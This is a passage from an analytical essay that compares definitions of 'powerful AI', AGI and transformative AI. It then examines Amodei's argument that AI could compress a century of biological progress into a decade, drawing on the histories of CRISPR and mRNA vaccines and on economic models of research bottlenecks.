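| HLMI, 2012–13 | Typical human | Most professions | – | – | Needed for some professions | None |
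| HLMI, from Grace and colleagues | Better and cheaper than workers | Every task | Unaided | – | Included | None |
| Bostrom's superintelligence | Greatly exceeds humans | Virtually all domains | – | – | Not required | None |
| Karnofsky's transformative AI (rough definition) | – | – | – | – | – | A change like the agricultural or industrial revolution |
| Karnofsky's PASTA | Able to replace human researchers | Science and technology | Almost complete | – | Unclear | None |

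### Four cases

Suppose a company builds a system that meets all of Amodei's requirements for a single copy, but it costs more than human workers and the company can afford to run only a hundred copies. This is not powerful AI. It is at least Virtuoso AGI, and it is AGI by OpenAI's charter if "outperform" describes ability and only remote work counts. It would probably score close to 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' test. It is not HLMI as Grace and colleagues define it, because of its cost. Whether it meets the older definition of HLMI depends on how many professions someone could practise entirely through a computer. It is superintelligence only if it is far better than a laureate.

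The system fits the wording of PASTA's definition, but a hundred extra researchers would hardly relieve the shortage of minds that made Karnofsky interested in PASTA. The system would be transformative only if those researchers discovered something extraordinary. But if costs fell 13-fold a year, the rate Roodman and Bye found, the same budget would pay for a million copies in about three and a half years.

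**Narrow tools that automate drug discovery.** These tools choose targets, design molecules and run the laboratory better than any drug company, but can do nothing else. They don't qualify as powerful AI, AGI, HLMI or superintelligence, because those definitions all require breadth. Morris and colleagues would class them as Superhuman Narrow AI, along with AlphaFold. The tools aren't PASTA either, since they automate only one part of science.

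These tools could still be transformative AI, because Karnofsky deliberately included systems that speed up one very important field and are limited elsewhere. Ending most disease might be comparable to the industrial revolution, though a steady supply of better medicines would fall well short of it. The tools could also deliver part of the medical progress that Amodei forecasts without a country of geniuses, so a sudden run of cures would not prove that powerful AI had arrived.

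**A system that is average at every job.** An AI that did each job as well as the typical person who holds it, using robots where necessary, for about the same cost, would easily meet Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI. It would also be Competent AGI, and it would probably pass Hendrycks and colleagues' test, since some jobs depend on nearly all of the ten abilities tested. The jobs it could do would qualify it as transformative AI under Karnofsky's detailed definition. It would probably be PASTA too, because research is a job, and Karnofsky thought systems merely as good as humans at making more such systems could cause explosive progress.

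But it isn't powerful AI or superintelligence, and it fails the later definition of HLMI because it is neither better nor cheaper than people. Strictly, it isn't AGI by OpenAI's charter either, since it matches human workers but doesn't outperform them. Yet it might change the economy more than the country of geniuses would, despite meeting a lower standard of intellect, because it could build houses and look after the elderly.

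**A banned country of geniuses.** In this case, a company has a system with everything on Amodei's list, but the government forbids anyone to use it. Powerful AI, PASTA and Virtuoso AGI have all arrived, because all three depend on what the system can do. The system would probably pass Hendrycks and colleagues' test, although Amodei's list doesn't guarantee this. The ban doesn't affect whether it meets either version of HLMI, but its lack of a body might. Whether it is a superintelligence depends on whether the whole country counts as one mind. OpenAI's AGI has arrived only if "outperform" in its definition refers to ability.

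An idle system is not transformative AI in the rough sense, because it has changed nothing. It might still qualify under the detailed definition, since it may be able to do the tasks that accounted for over half of the world's wages in 2016. Karnofsky accepted that neither of his definitions strictly implied the other.

### What is peculiar to powerful AI

The requirement for millions of fast copies is the only part of the definition unique to powerful AI. Combined with the requirement for Nobel laureate-level ability, it rules out both a single brilliant machine and a huge workforce of mediocre ones. Amodei's forecast about biology depends on both the number of copies and their ability.

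The definition of powerful AI, like some other definitions, does not require a physical body, and Amodei expects people to keep an advantage in physical work for a significant time. He also points out that even if AI could do everything better, people would still have work as long as AI remained expensive at some tasks. He therefore thinks the human economy may continue to make sense "even a little past" the arrival of the country of geniuses. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, so well and so cheaply that human labour becomes obsolete.

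The definition of powerful AI doesn't require any effect on the world, which has a logical advantage. If it included curing most diseases, Amodei's forecast that powerful AI will cure them would be true by definition. As it stands, the forecast could turn out to be wrong, because the country of geniuses could exist for ten years while medicine advanced at its usual pace.

### Is it a good headline milestone?

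Powerful AI has advantages over transformative AI as a milestone for timeline forecasts. Transformative AI, in the rough sense, arrives only once the world has changed, which is too late for anyone who wants to prepare. Its date also depends on regulators, customers and robotics, whereas the date of powerful AI depends mostly on AI research and the supply of chips.

The high standard also makes it harder to claim that powerful AI already exists. In 2023, two prominent researchers argued that the language models of the time were already AGI. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested a similar claim, that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held under only one of five families of definitions. Nobody could have made a comparable case then that a country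 of geniuses existed.

The main disadvantage of the definition of powerful AI is that a system must have all six properties, so the predicted date is when the last of them arrives. Much of what people fear or hope for could happen earlier. Hendrycks and colleagues note that AI able to engineer a pandemic or attack power grids could arrive before AGI. They use the term "Recursive AI" for systems that carry out all of AI research and development without people. Such systems would not need to write good novels or understand immunology.

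Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* avoids some of this difficulty by describing powerful AI in terms of the work it could take over: AI research, remote scientific work in most fields, and most white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. It also distinguishes being able to do any one of these jobs from having enough chips to do all of them at once. In its sketch of how Anthropic's forecast could come true, AI research is fully automated a month before powerful AI arrives. The earlier date matters more for anyone worried about losing control of AI development.

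Morris and colleagues prefer a series of levels to one endpoint for similar reasons, and *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) opposes making AGI the field's single goal. A new name does not solve this problem, and many people treat "powerful AI" and "AGI" as synonyms, as Redwood Research does in its title. This makes it easy to mistakenly compare forecasts of quite different systems.

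Aguilera Briones also asks who has the authority to write a definition, to certify that a system meets it, and to change it. A company's stake in the answer makes its definition less suitable as a public standard, although it does not make the definition wrong. Amodei runs a company that is trying to build powerful AI, Anthropic has reworded his definition more than once, and no outside body is responsible for certifying that a system meets it. OpenAI has the same conflict of interest over AGI.

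Powerful AI is a sensible milestone for forecasts about science and medicine, because the argument for rapid progress there relies on nearly every property in the definition. It is a poor milestone for warnings about danger, and the automation of AI research is a better one. Even in forecasts about medicine, it would help to give separate dates for the first system at the level of a Nobel laureate and for millions of copies of it.

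## The argument that a few discoveries drive most of biology

Amodei's forecast of up to a century's progress in a decade depends on his view that a few major discoveries drive most of biology. Amodei sets out the argument in a few paragraphs of *Machines of Loving Grace*. It has seven premises:

1. Biologists make about one major discovery a year, and together these discoveries drive more than half of progress in the field.
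2. Most of them are tools or techniques for measuring living systems or altering them precisely.
3. The same few people often make them repeatedly, which suggests skill and not random search.
4. Many could have come years earlier than they did.
5. Many began as cheap projects or afterthoughts, which suggests that they needed ingenuity more than money.
6. Many, perhaps most, do not depend on one another, so researchers could work on them at the same time.
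7. Everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from them.

He concludes that the returns to intelligence are high, by which he means that many more talented, creative researchers could make major discoveries at least ten times as often, and that progress in general would speed up by as much.

Amodei's examples include the gene editor CRISPR, genome sequencing, new kinds of microscope and mRNA vaccines. He also lists optogenetics, which makes a neuron fire when light shines on it, and CAR-T, a therapy that reprograms immune cells to attack cancer. A few are ideas, such as the germ theory of disease. He supports the premises only with examples like these and his own experience as a biologist, but others have collected evidence on most of the premises.

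### How many discoveries are tools

Two counts of the Nobel Prizes awarded for methods differ widely. Krauss (2026), in *Discovery tools*, classified 149 (28%) of the 533 prizewinning discoveries from 1901 to 2022 as new methods or instruments. Greenwald (2012), in *There is Nothing so Theoretical as a Good Method*, classified 82% of the science awards from 1991 to 2011 as awards for methods, and 91% of those in medicine.

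Most of the gap comes from definitions. Greenwald divided the awards only into method and theory, so he counted the detection of the neutrino as method. In over half of the medicine awards he classed as method, the winners had used existing methods. The rest were for new methods, and they make up about 42% of the medicine awards, or roughly one every two years. Some chemistry prizes also go to biological tools, such as PCR, a technique for copying DNA, and some important tools have not won a prize. Amodei's figure of one major discovery a year is therefore about right, although he also writes that "a few discoveries per decade" produced most of our basic understanding of biology.

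Nobody has measured what share of progress these discoveries drive, and it may not be measurable. CRISPR would not exist without genome sequencing, so a medicine made with CRISPR could not have been made without both. If each tool gets full credit for whatever would have been impossible without it, the shares add up to far more than 100%.

Amodei supports his emphasis on tools with the biologist Sydney Brenner's remark that science advances through "new techniques, new discoveries and new ideas, probably in that order". In *Life sentences*, Brenner (2002) traced the remark to his notes for a 1980 talk, where he had written that progress depended on the "interplay" of the three. *Nature*'s report of the talk omitted that word.

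Tools often come from research that had nothing to do with making tools. The enzyme that made PCR practical came from a bacterium that lives in hot springs, and the light-sensitive protein in optogenetics came from algae. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* argues that tools such as CRISPR ultimately derive from deeper knowledge of biology. If so, a tenfold increase in major discoveries would also need a good deal more of the ordinary research they build on.

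### Skill, luck and good laboratories

Amodei's own examples show that the same people make major discoveries repeatedly. Karl Deisseroth and Edward Boyden developed optogenetics in 2005. Deisseroth's laboratory later produced CLARITY, which makes brain tissue transparent, and Boyden's produced expansion microscopy, which swells tissue so that an ordinary microscope can show finer detail. Amodei names all three as important advances in neuroscience. Feng Zhang, a co-author of the 2005 optogenetics paper, later led one of the first teams to edit human cells with CRISPR.

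This would be extremely unlikely if everyone had the same chance. Suppose 10,000 heads of laboratories were equally likely to make each of 30 major discoveries. Those discoveries form 435 pairs, and each pair has a one in 10,000 chance of sharing a discoverer, so the expected number of repeats is about 0.04.

But some scientists could have a better chance of making major discoveries without being more talented. Deisseroth, Boyden and Zhang had worked in the same laboratory, and a successful laboratory provides training, money and early news of what other people are trying. Early success may also make later success more likely, an effect called cumulative advantage.

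Krauss's evidence suggests that cumulative advantage is not the whole explanation. He examined the ten tools that scientists used most in later Nobel-winning discoveries, including PCR, the electron microscope and X-ray diffraction. Most of their inventors were little known and had made no major discovery before, so they had no fame to benefit from. The inventors were 34 on average, compared with 39 for other Nobel discoverers, and only three of the ten tools came from universities ranked in the world's top 50.

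Luck contributed to some discoveries. *Predictable serendipity* (2026), another of Krauss's studies, found reports of luck in about one in six of more than 750 major discoveries, and *Scientific Creativity* cites an analysis that puts the share at about a quarter. But Krauss argues that most of the lucky discoveries came soon after someone had built a new instrument, and that other people with the same instrument could have made the same discoveries.

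He found that eight of the ten inventors had trained in more than one field, compared with 54% of other Nobel discoverers. This is particularly favourable to Amodei, because if combining fields helps people invent tools, a system at laureate level in most fields should be unusually good at inventing them. But the inventors also had practical skill. Ernst Ruska built the electron microscope by refining one lens after another, and an AI would need robots or human assistants to do that sort of work.

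### How late was CRISPR?

CRISPR is Amodei's main example of a discovery that came late. He writes that biologists had known since the 1980s that CRISPR was part of the bacterial immune system, and that it took another 25 years for anyone to realise it could edit genes. The first claim is wrong, because biologists in the 1980s knew only that the sequence existed.

In 1987 Yoshizumi Ishino and colleagues in Japan found an odd stretch of DNA in the bacterium *E. coli*, in which short identical sequences alternated with "spacers" that all differed. They did not know its function. Francisco Mojica, then a doctoral student in Spain, found similar repeats in a salt-loving microbe. According to *The CRISPR-Cas System and Clinical Applications of CRISPR-Based Gene Editing in Hematology*, he had to search the literature by hand to find the Japanese paper.

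The Broad Institute's *CRISPR Timeline* dates Mojica's first report to 1993. In 2000 he recognised that repeats in many microbes belonged to one family, and in 2005 he reported that the spacers matched the DNA of viruses. He correctly inferred that bacteria keep pieces of viral DNA to recognise the same virus when it returns. Mètode's *The Nobel Prize that went by* says that several journals had rejected the paper, unwilling to believe such a claim from a researcher at a little-known place.

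Experiments followed fairly quickly. In 2006 Eugene Koonin's team proposed how such an immune system might work. Drug Discovery News' *Science Milestone* reports that this prompted Philippe Horvath, at the food company Danisco, to test the idea. In 2007 Horvath, Rodolphe Barrangou and colleagues showed that changing the spacers in a yoghurt-making bacterium changed which viruses it could resist.

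Other laboratories then worked out the mechanism. The bacterium makes an RNA copy of a spacer, and the copy guides a protein to the matching DNA, which the protein cuts. In 2012 Emmanuelle Charpentier, Jennifer Doudna and colleagues reduced the system to one protein and one guide RNA that researchers could design to match a chosen DNA sequence. They also pointed out its potential for editing genes, as Fessl recounts in *Ten Years of CRISPR*. Several teams used the system in human cells early in 2013.

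Building a working CRISPR editor took longer than thinking of one. In 2008, about a year after researchers showed that CRISPR was an immune system, Luciano Marraffini and Erik Sontheimer suggested that a way of destroying any chosen DNA sequence could be useful outside bacteria. It took about five years to produce a working editor.

| Years | What happened | Could better thinking have saved time? |
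|---|---|---|
| 1987–1993 | Two groups find the repeats in different microbes | Hardly, with no complete genomes to compare |
| 1993–2000 | Complete genomes appear, and Mojica sees that the repeats are one family | A little, towards the end |
| 2000–2005 | Mojica matches spacers to viruses, and journals reject the paper | Yes, most of it |
| 2005–2007 | Experiments confirm the immune function | Hardly |
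| 2007–2012 | Laboratories identify the parts and simplify them | Some, by running more experiments at once |
| 2012–2013 | Several teams edit human cells | Hardly |

*CRISPR/Cas-Mediated Genome Engineering in Plants* attributes the long early mystery to a lack of the viral and other sequences that the spacers would match, and even the cleverest researchers could not have found a match that was not in the databases. At a rough guess, ideal researchers would have saved about five years before 2005 and two or three afterwards. Editing would then have arrived around 2005 instead of 2013. That would have been a large benefit to patients, but it would have shortened the 26-year history by less than a third.

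AI should save the kind of time they could have saved. In a passage of his history of CRISPR that WBUR (2016) published, the geneticist Eric Lander notes that biologists found the repeats, their function and one of the key RNA molecules by exploring large sets of genetic data, often public ones. A million copies could search every public genome for unexplained patterns in days. Lander's history is contentious. His institute was in a patent dispute with Doudna's university, and The Scientist's *“Heroes of CRISPR” Disputed* reports that she called his account of her laboratory factually incorrect. But they were arguing about who deserved credit, which does not affect the sequence of events.

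Having CRISPR earlier would also have mattered less than it might seem, because CRISPR was not the first programmable gene editor. *The State-of-the-Art of Gene Editing and its Application to Viral Infections* describes two older kinds, zinc-finger nucleases and TALENs. Researchers had to engineer a new protein for each target with these older editors, whereas CRISPR requires only a new guide RNA.

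### mRNA vaccines and penicillin

Amodei also cites mRNA vaccines, which he says lacked support from other scientists. An mRNA vaccine gives the body's cells genetic instructions for making a harmless piece of a virus, which the immune system learns to recognise. Researchers could make mRNA in the laboratory by 1984 and had shown by 1990 that mice would produce proteins from injected mRNA. But injected mRNA also caused inflammation and broke down quickly.

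Katalin Karikó spent the 1990s at the University of Pennsylvania trying to turn mRNA into medicines. Funders repeatedly turned her down, and the university demoted her. In 2005 she and Drew Weissman showed that changing one of mRNA's chemical building blocks largely prevented the inflammation that lab-made mRNA causes. *Nature* rejected the paper, and few people noticed when another journal published it. They won the Nobel Prize for this work in 2023.

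Better-supported researchers could probably have found this modification years earlier, since it took only fairly quick experiments on cells. But the Covid vaccines of 2020 also needed tiny fat particles to carry the mRNA into cells, which other groups had spent decades improving. And they needed a way to hold the virus's spike protein in the right shape, which researchers worked out for a related coronavirus only a few years before the pandemic. Solving Karikó's problem in 1995 would not have produced the same vaccine in 2010 unless someone had also developed the other parts sooner.

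Karikó's story is better evidence of poor judgement by funders than of a shortage of talent. Ten more researchers like her would have applied to the same committees. A country of geniuses would avoid this problem if its owners let it choose its own projects and paid for the experiments, but not if it had to compete for grants.

Penicillin is a stronger example of delay. *The virtue of innovation* notes that two scientists had seen mould suppress bacteria 58 years before Alexander Fleming did, and that a book with a 60-page section on such effects had just come out when he made his observation. After Fleming's observation, chemists still took more than ten years to produce the drug effectively. The waste is obvious now because we know which observation mattered. In 1875 it was one curiosity among thousands, and a scientist who wanted to be sure of finding penicillin would have had to follow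 up many others. Millions of AI copies could read about and assess far more of these leads than people can, but someone would still have to test the promising ones experimentally.

### Cheap side projects

Krauss's figures support Amodei's claim that major discoveries can be cheap. Six of the ten tools cost less than $1,000 to develop in 2025 prices. Ernest Lawrence built his first working particle accelerator for about $25 in 1929, equivalent to $467 now, and Kary Mullis said PCR needed little more than a test tube, simple reagents and a source of heat.

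These figures cover materials for the first version of each tool, but not salaries, failed attempts or the cost of making the tool useful to other people. Lawrence's larger accelerators soon cost a hundred times as much. PCR, the most recent of the ten, dates from 1985. Some later biology depends on much more expensive work, such as the Human Genome Project, which cost almost $3 billion and prompted much of the improvement in sequencing since then.

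The argument also has a selection problem. Most research projects are small, so most discoveries would come from small projects even if large ones produced more discoveries per dollar. To show that ingenuity matters more than money, someone would have to compare how often small and large projects succeed, counting the cheap ones that failed.

In his 1980 talk, Brenner said many young biologists worried that material resources and logistics counted for more than intellectual ability in some areas of biology. Twenty-two years later, he added a sarcastic reference to large-scale genome sequencing. Sequencing is among the major discoveries Amodei lists, so at least one of them relied heavily on the "massive resource concentration" that he thinks is not the main driver.

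### Discoveries made at the same time

To make ten major discoveries in the time that one takes now, researchers must be able to work on many at once. Amodei thinks most of them are independent enough for this. A discovery has to wait if it needs something nobody has made yet, as CRISPR needed sequenced genomes. Dependence on an existing tool is common but causes no delay. Krauss found that inventors usually set out to overcome a limitation of such a tool. Arne Tiselius, for example, developed electrophoresis, which separates proteins with an electric field, partly to get past the limits of the ultracentrifuge that his supervisor had recently built.

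Simultaneous discovery gives some idea of how long a discovery is possible before someone makes it. Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that it is normal for several people to make the same discovery independently. He and Elinor Barber examined 264 such cases, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and the rest had more. CRISPR's history fits this pattern. Another group independently reported the match between spacers and viruses in 2005, a team led by Virginijus Šikšnys reached much the same result as Charpentier and Doudna in 2012, and the first papers on human cells came out within weeks of one another.

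Suppose that once a discovery becomes possible, people come upon it at random at a steady rate. The average wait for the first discoverer then equals the average gap between the first and the second. If that gap is typically a year, a discovery is typically possible for about a year before anyone makes it, and ten times as many researchers would bring it forward by about eleven months. Short gaps therefore suggest that few discoveries go unmade for decades after they become possible.

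This estimate is probably too low, because second discoverers tend to give up once they read the first one's paper, which removes the long gaps from the record. A new instrument can also prompt many people to look at the same time, as in Krauss's account of serendipity, where discoveries come soon after new tools. That account helps Amodei in another way, since it implies that new tools quickly lead to further discoveries.

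Amodei thinks there are "hundreds of these discoveries waiting to be made", but the delays in his examples imply fewer. By Little's law, a standard result in queueing theory, the average number of things waiting equals their arrival rate multiplied by their average wait. If one major discovery becomes possible each year and waits 25 years, Amodei's figure for CRISPR, then 25 are waiting at any time. If the wait is eight years, eight are waiting. There could be hundreds only if discoveries become possible much faster than people make them, or if many are so difficult that people would have missed them for centuries.

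A country of geniuses that made ten major discoveries a year would use up a backlog of 25 in about three years. After that, it could keep up the pace only if its discoveries made new ones possible ten times as fast as discoveries do now.

### Ideas getting harder to find

Adding researchers has had discouraging results so far. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) defines research productivity as the rate of progress divided by the effective number of researchers, and finds it falling in almost every area examined. Doubling the density of computer chips, for example, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Warsh, in *The great productivity stagnation*, quotes the paper's estimate that research productivity in the US economy as a whole halves every 13 years.

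Medicine shows the same pattern. In Bloom and colleagues' figures, research effort on new drugs rose about ninefold between 1970 and 2014, but the number of new drugs a year less than doubled, so productivity fell by a factor of about five.

A decline of that size means productivity halves roughly every 20 years. If drugs become harder to find because of progress itself, rather than the passing of time, a century's worth of progress would involve five halvings even if it took only a decade. Finding drugs at ten times today's rate would then take ten times today's research effort at the start and about 320 times at the end. The number of copies of the AI might well grow that fast, but research effort here also includes laboratories and trials, which would not.

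Amodei has two good replies. First, Bloom and colleagues measure effort by spending, so their figures show what happens when companies and universities hire more people of ordinary ability, while his claim concerns exceptional people. Second, drugs are the end products of biology, and their cost has risen partly because regulators demand larger trials, so the increase is weak evidence about whether tools have become harder to invent.

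In *The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science*, Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann (2026) used machine learning to classify more than three million articles. They found that the share mainly contributing new methods rose from about 20% in 1980 to 40% in 2019, while the total number of articles also grew. If biologists still make only about one major discovery a year, this growth in methods papers has done little to increase the number of great tools, though cheap computers may just have made minor methods easier to publish. The finding doesn't settle what millions of researchers at the level of Nobel laureates would do, because there have never been that many.

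### AlphaFold as a proof of principle

Amodei's best evidence from AI itself is AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind built to predict protein shapes from sequences of amino acids. Working out one shape in the laboratory can take months or years. Scientists had spent decades trying to model the physics of folding, with limited success. In 2020 AlphaFold came close to laboratory accuracy on most of the proteins in a regular prediction contest, and by 2022 DeepMind had released predictions for about 200 million proteins.

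This refutes the view, which Amodei attributes to many biologists, that AI can only analyse data and cannot make up for missing experiments, because for many proteins a prediction now replaces the experiment. It also shows that existing data can contain the answer to a famous problem even when nobody can extract it, which Amodei believes is true of biology in general.

AlphaFold could do this because it learned from an unusually good set of data, about 170,000 structures that experimenters had worked out over half a century and deposited in a public archive in a standard form. Amodei himself complains that most biological data are noisy and miss much of what matters, so there may not be many other problems with data this good. People also chose the problem, designed the program and set up the contest that measured its progress. As King's College London points out, without help from human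 experts AlphaFold gave no new insight into why proteins fold as they do.

It is therefore evidence that a narrow AI system can be a major discovery, but not that a general one can make major discoveries. Amodei grants that it is a narrow tool in a narrow domain, and he expects powerful AI to design more programs like it. *Nature* headlined its review of Krauss's *The Engine of Scientific Discovery* (2026) with a similar claim, that AI systems are most useful as designers of new scientific tools.

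### From ten times the discoveries to ten times the progress

Suppose that Amodei is right about everything so far, and AI raises the rate of major discoveries tenfold. If they drive a share s of progress and the rest continues at its old pace, total progress speeds up by

10s + (1 − s).

When s is one half, this comes to 5.5, so five to ten years would bring about 28 to 55 years of progress instead of 50 to 100. If major discoveries drove 90% of progress, overall progress would be 9.1 times as fast. To get the full tenfold increase, Amodei needs his last premise, that everything else mostly follows from these discoveries.

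The formula treats major discoveries and ordinary research as separate contributions that add up. In practice, one often has to come before the other. If half of a new treatment's development time is spent waiting for the right tool and half on ordinary work with that tool, making the first half ten times faster shortens the total by only 45%, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The work after a discovery can take years. The first approved CRISPR medicine, a treatment for two inherited blood disorders, reached the market in late 2023, eleven years after Charpentier and Doudna's paper.

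Many treatments can go through this second stage at once, so a long delay for each one need not limit how many arrive per year. But ten times as many tools would produce ten times as many treatments only if laboratories and hospitals could handle ten times as many projects.

Amodei's claim that the rest "follows" therefore requires both that major discoveries make the rest possible and that there is enough capacity to carry it out. CRISPR and sequencing are good evidence for the first condition. For the second, he relies on his expectation that AI will do nearly all of biologists' work. If AI can speed up ordinary research tenfold, total progress rises tenfold whatever share of it comes from major discoveries. Otherwise, the special importance of those discoveries gets him only a little over halfway to a tenfold increase.

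## What limits the returns to more intelligence

Laboratory capacity is only one of the things that could limit a country of geniuses. Amodei analyses these limits using the economic concept of factors of production, the inputs that output depends on. More of one input helps only while there is enough of the others. In his example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from extra pilots. He treats intelligence as one of these inputs and asks of any task "how much does being smarter help", and how soon.

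He therefore rejects two extreme views. The first is that superior intelligence will transform the world within days, which he thinks ignores the time it takes to build hardware and run experiments. The second is that it will add very little, because data and society limit the pace of progress. In a footnote, he says the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matthew Yglesias have raised the second view as a serious concern, though he doubts that either fully believes it.

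### Amodei's five limiting factors

The speed of events in the outside world limits how much intelligence can accelerate research. Cells take time to grow, and many experiments cannot start until an earlier one has finished. A cure for cancer may therefore take some minimum time, however clever its developers are.

A lack of data can limit what more intelligence achieves. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do much better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

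Some systems are intrinsically complex. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies moving under one another's gravity, small errors grow exponentially. If they double every two days, measuring the starting positions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 20 days, because errors grow a thousandfold in about ten doublings.

People also impose constraints through laws, habits and governments. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has greatly reduced the benefits of nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators, although all three work well technically.

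Physical laws are the last factor. Nothing travels faster than light, for example, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

Amodei expects these factors to constrain intelligence heavily at first and less over time, as it "routes around" them. Scientists might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, or build instruments to collect missing data. They might also help governments improve clinical trials. Amodei treats only physical laws as absolute limits. For him, the key question is how fast this happens and in what order, and he guesses the answer for each field.

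### Amdahl's law

A formula from computing makes part of the question exact. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can be divided among them. The same reasoning applies to research. If a share s of a project's time cannot be shortened, and AI does everything else k times faster, the whole project speeds up by

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k).

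The speed-up never exceeds 1/s, however large k becomes, so a tenfold speed-up requires s to be 10% or less. The table uses the lowest and highest speeds in Amodei's range for a copy.

| Share of time that cannot be shortened | AI does the rest 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 25% | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
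| 1% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

Better thinking can reduce s, which the formula treats as fixed. Suppose a ten-year project includes 30 rounds of experiments, and cells need two months to grow in each round. The project then involves five years of waiting, so it can go at most twice as fast. If better researchers learned enough from each round to finish in six, only one year of waiting would remain, and the project could go up to ten times as fast. Amodei expects AI to help in this way, but thinks some rounds are unavoidable because nobody can deduce everything from what is already known.

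### Faster projects and more projects

Amdahl's law limits how soon one project finishes, but not how many projects can run at once. Suppose a field has 100 projects under way and each takes ten years, so ten finish every year. If AI halves the time per project and the field runs 1,000 at once, 200 will finish every year, 20 times as many as before.

These extra results would start to arrive only after five years. A more serious limit is that a decade allows only two five-year projects in sequence, while a century allows ten projects in sequence at the old pace. A country of geniuses could therefore produce a century's worth of separate results in a decade, but not a discovery that needs ten projects in sequence.

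In his essay, Amodei is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, but open to the idea of 1,000 years in five to ten. These views seem inconsistent, because both scenarios require a speed-up of at least a hundredfold. They make sense together if each experiment has a fixed delay and there is almost no limit on how many can run in parallel. But a thousand projects need ten times as many laboratories and animals as a hundred do, and the money to pay for them.

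### What a research budget can buy

The economist Benjamin Jones modeled Amodei's question in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), with money as the constraint. Research in his model consists of many tasks, each done by people or machines, and a laboratory divides a fixed budget among the tasks to progress as fast as it can.

The result depends on how well more of one task can make up for less of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is zero, tasks combine in fixed proportions, like planes and pilots. Jones cites a study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, whose typical estimate corresponds to a σ of about 0.5. That study compared combinations of people, so it is only indirect evidence about machines.

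Suppose AI makes some tasks free but does not affect others, which used to take a share s of the budget. Jones's formulas imply that progress speeds up by at most

(1/s)^(1/(1 − σ)).

With σ at zero, the maximum speed-up is 1/s, as in Amdahl's law. With σ at 0.5, it is 1/s². For example, machines and other non-labour inputs account for about a third of research spending, so s is about two-thirds. If these inputs became infinitely productive, that alone would make progress 1.5 times as fast. Moving the freed money to the remaining tasks would give another factor of 1.5, making progress 2.25 times as fast overall.

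With σ at 0.5, a tenfold speed-up is possible only if AI leaves no more than 32% of the original spending unaffected. Jones concludes that AI would have to take over about half of human researchers' work and also make the machines' work vastly more productive. If AI did 90% of the researchers' work, the speed-up would be at most 225-fold. He therefore thinks that the share of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them.

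Biology may be less favourable than this, because AI does not make microscopes or animal houses free. Suppose AI did all the human work at no cost, with robots taking over the bench work, but spending on equipment, materials and buildings stayed the same. These take about a third of the budget, so the speed-up would be at most ninefold with σ at 0.5 and threefold with σ at zero. Amodei's tenfold speed-up is slightly above the higher limit. A larger budget would help, since progress in the model initially rises in proportion to spending. But it would not make cells grow faster, so Amdahl's law would still apply to each project.

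Jones also argues from experience that the bottlenecks are strong. He says his computer takes a minute to invert a large matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economists' understanding of the economy has not advanced at anything like that rate.

### Where to put geniuses

*Digital Abundance and Scarce Genius* proposed that digital technology makes labour and capital plentiful but cannot duplicate "genius", and that this scarcity helps explain why growth has not risen. If so, artificial geniuses would supply the scarce input.

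*Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) models how organisations would use AI geniuses. In the model, questions lie on a line from 0 to 1, with one known answer in the middle. Routine workers extrapolate from that answer, and their work is worth 1 − d/q at a distance d from it and nothing beyond a distance of q. A genius can answer any question correctly but needs more effort for distant ones, so the net value of its work is 1 − ηd², where η measures the difficulty of creating new knowledge.

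If q is 0.25 and η is 2, then at a distance of 0.05 from existing knowledge, a routine answer is worth 0.8 and a genius's is worth 0.995, so using a genius adds little. At 0.25, the routine answer is worthless, while the genius's is worth 0.875. At 0.5, the extra effort reduces the genius's contribution to 0.5. A manager with only a few geniuses should therefore assign them to questions at the edge of existing knowledge, where ordinary experts have just begun to fail, rather than to the most distant questions.

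Agrawal and colleagues then add an unlimited supply of AI geniuses that need at least as much effort as human ones. The human geniuses move to the most distant questions, where their advantage over AI is greatest, and AI takes the questions they leave and those nobody had time to answer. Routine workers keep their jobs at first, because organisations are slow to change. Later they lose all their work if AI is efficient enough. With these numbers, it would be efficient enough even if it needed 50% more effort than a human genius.

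By then every question has been answered, so adding another genius brings no return, even though the geniuses are as able as before. The model omits most of Amodei's limiting factors, since its geniuses need no experiments and don't have to come up with the questions.

*The Economics of Superabundant AI* (Garicano, 2025) considers whether there will be enough tasks for AI to do. Turning a vague need into a task costs money, because someone has to specify the job, supply the data, verify the result and make it safe to pay for. If this costs less than the AI's work is worth, firms will keep creating tasks. Otherwise there will be more computing power than tasks to use it on.

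He also points out that many tasks still need a person to take responsibility. By 2017 AI was beating radiologists on some benchmarks, but demand and pay for radiologists have since reached record levels. Real cases vary more than benchmarks do, and liability keeps a person involved in each one.

### Weak links in the whole economy

Economists call a task that everything else depends on a weak link. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, built a model of the US economy in which every task is essential. If all tasks but one had infinite output, total output would equal the output of the one that remained. (This Jones is Charles, not Benjamin.)

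In Jones and Tonetti's model, AI speeds up growth, but slowly. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last weak links. They describe these figures as preliminary. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) adds that weak links may delay the benefits of AI while hastening the harm, because an attacker needs to break only one link.

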